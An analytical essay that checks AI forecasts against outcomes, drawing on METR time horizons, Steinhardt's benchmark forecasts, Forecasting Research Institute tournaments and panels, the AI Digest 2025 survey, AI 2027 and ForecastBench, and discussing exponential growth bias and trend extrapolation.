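With AI, people dispute the growth rate, the right measure and how long the growth will last. METR's data alone support doubling times from 89 to 196 days. People who expect less growth than a trend implies may have misjudged the curve, or they may expect money or chips to run out, so their disagreement alone isn't evidence of bias.

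Asking forecasters for their assumptions separately can distinguish arithmetic errors from disagreements about future growth. Suppose someone accepts that the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and will double every four months for two years, but expects it to reach about 50 hours. Six doublings give 768 hours, so this person has made an arithmetic error and should change either the forecast or the assumptions. Someone who expects growth to stop after one year should arrive at 96 hours. That forecast may turn out wrong, but it is consistent with its assumptions, so exponential growth bias is not a reason to dismiss it.

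The people who follow AI most closely are less exposed to the bias than the Swiss students were. They usually see doubling times and log charts, often argue about dates, and can use a calculator. People underestimated least under these conditions, and the students in Vilnius who worked from a log chart even guessed too high. The studies that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues review suggest that expertise alone offers little protection. But professional forecasters can calculate the curve correctly, so their errors are more likely to come from the growth rate they assume.

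Schonger and Sele's result on changes in the growth rate is probably the most relevant to AI. If ability doubles every four months rather than every seven, it will be 86 times greater after five years, but people who judge by feel will probably treat a dispute over the two rates as a technicality.

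## AI forecasts checked against what happened

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared forecasts for June 2022 with the actual results. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but Google's Minerva solved 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam-style test, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video benchmark, but too high on a test of whether image-recognition networks withstand deliberately altered pictures.

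The forecasters expected gains on MATH to speed up, so linear thinking doesn't explain why their forecast was too low. They predicted a gain of six percentage points in the first year and an average of 13 a year after that, reaching about 52% by 2025. Measured in log odds, their first-year gain was almost exactly a quarter of their four-year gain. The shape of their curve was reasonable, but the rate was about four times too low, and Minerva nearly reached their four-year forecast in under a year. By 2025 the best models solved more than 97% of a 500-problem sample.

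The timing also involved some luck, because Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. One day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired bad forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, and the prizes were small. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, thought the result would very probably have exceeded his own 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about \$2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for that year. Steinhardt himself had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

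Scores on new benchmarks are prone to such jumps because few people have yet tried to do well on them. A reader of Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a language test whose best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who had looked at cases like this would have given a much wider range.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. In his own reasoning,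 Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). By 2025 it could score 38 of their 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

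| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table clearly weren't independent, since better language models raised all the scores together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

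Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general reluctance to expect fast technical progress can't fully explain why they underestimated AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

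### Fourteen percent against 33%

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

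The gap is less impressive when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts' forecast amounted to two. If the 15 were a random sample of such problems, a score of five would be compatible with a true success rate between 15% and 58%. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them.

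The benchmark's problems also change over time. The forecasting question uses the highest score on any set, so the result for 2026 can't be below 33% even if later sets are harder. Because many models attempt small sets, the highest score will usually include some luck. The experts' forecasts were probably still too low, but "four years early" is a poor measure of their error.

### The panel's forecast for the time horizon

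In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

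This isn't yet an error for the experts, whose number was still slightly above the result. But almost eight months remained, and the record can only rise. The forecast's likely weakness is easy to find:

$$1.5 \times 2^{255/204} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

Here 255 is the number of days from the start of the survey to the end of the year, and 204 is the doubling time in days of the 80% horizon since 2019. The experts' answer is therefore almost the same as a correct extension of the long-run exponential trend, whatever method they used. With the faster doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI estimated, the answer would be 6 hours.

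The longer-range answers are more cautious. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings from the median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. At the long-run rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. The two medians may come from different people, and an expert may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but one that large needs an explanation, such as a shortage of money or chips.

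### What 421 people expected of 2025

The clearest examples of both overestimates and underestimates come from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
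| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The benchmark figures in the second column include OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open.)

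These forecasters predicted benchmark results much better than the forecasters of 2021 did. Their ranges were also fairly well calibrated. On average across the seven questions, 77% of their 80% intervals contained the true value. Their intervals for revenue were the worst, and only 58% of those contained it.

Some errors came from overreacting to news. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high just after o3's jump. Scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled at 81%, though several people had reasonably argued that scores usually climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch has no good explanation for the stall.

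The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and roughly half of that error came from an outdated starting point. The survey put starting revenue at \$4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the three companies were probably earning at a rate of about \$6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about \$22 billion from the higher starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed that earlier growth of two to three times would continue.

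Respondents' general outlook made little difference to their scores. Those who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts and scored slightly worse than the others, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

### AI 2027 and the moving Metaculus date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research within about two years, and progress then accelerates sharply. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later raised the figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after three years and one month at 65% of the predicted pace, or after two years and eight months at 75%.

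That conversion is only a rough guide because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research. The delay will grow if this feedback is weaker than the scenario assumes, and could shrink if it arrives late but is strong. The scenario was also faster than some of the team's own forecasts. One author expected AGI in 2027 when the writing began, but in 2028 by the time the scenario was published.

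The team's dates have since moved slightly closer again, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The team's original forecasting model used METR's time horizon to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's trend has held up well, but the predicted date depends just as much on how long a time horizon the team thinks AI would need before a company made that choice, which past data can't determine.

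Metaculus forecasters have moved in the other direction, pushing back their median date for the first "weakly general AI" from April 2027 to August 2028 while most measures of AI ability were rising faster than before. Neither date has arrived, so the change doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong. It may also have little to do with general ability. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a demanding Turing test and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date depends partly on whether any company chooses to build and enter such a system.

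The answers a question offers can distort a forecast too. The institute's panel also estimated which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. *A major flaw* (2025) argues that even the "slow progress" scenario describes something close to AGI. A panelist who expects much less than that has no suitable answer.

### Schrittwieser's three predictions

In a September 2025 post, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser complained that people were mistaking AI's current limits for lasting ones, much as many had dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020. He made three predictions by extending the trends in METR's time horizon and in results on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI work with human work.

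| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models work autonomously for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Early at 50% success, missed at 80% |
| At least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | Depends on the definition of "matches" |
| Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The eight-hour prediction required METR's horizon to double about every six months from GPT-5 onwards, a little faster than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, and the whole 95% interval for Mythos Preview was above eight hours in May. The prediction was therefore right about METR's chart, and somewhat cautious. But at 80% success, the best published horizon by then was just over three hours. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for a day.

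The same problem is worse for the prediction about experts. GDPval uses separate assignments with clear instructions, and a model could match professionals on all of them without being able to decide which assignments are worth doing. Schrittwieser was right that people underrate steady trends, but he risked applying a correct trend to an outcome it doesn't determine.

### Straight lines against expert judgement

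The 2022 tournament offers the broadest comparison. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple programs, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps better than the no-change program but not better than the trend program. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple programs can easily predict, so the results are not strong evidence for extending trends.

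ForecastBench measures how accurately AI models predict real events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

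The institute's panel expected the models to take longer. Superforecasters thought AI would beat the benchmark in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The straight-line forecast was about four months late, and the experts' forecast may prove to be years late.

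Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes what the result means. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the models are being compared with old scores on different questions. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. The panel had also forecast that models would beat the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them. Copying accounts for some of the early progress behind the straight line. GPT-4.5 led the October ranking partly by repeating the market prices in its instructions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

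Linear extrapolation has also predicted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index well. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast a best score of 169 for the end of 2026, roughly January's 154 plus a year's growth of 15.5 points. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. But her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked clearly too low by early March, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

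But straight-line extrapolations can fail too. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend soon broke, and continuing it until today would have cost more than any company could pay. The S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons made the opposite error, predicting a slowdown too early. Trend lines have therefore worked best over one or two years, for the quantity actually measured, and while developers could still afford the next step.

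This evidence comes from perhaps two dozen AI questions, which are not a random sample. Researchers write benchmarks for things that models can't yet do, so early scores are low, and a score of 7% has far more room to surprise people by rising than by falling. Badly wrong forecasts also attract more attention than roughly correct ones. Respondents to the 2025 survey were mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half of the respondents expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030.

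The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.
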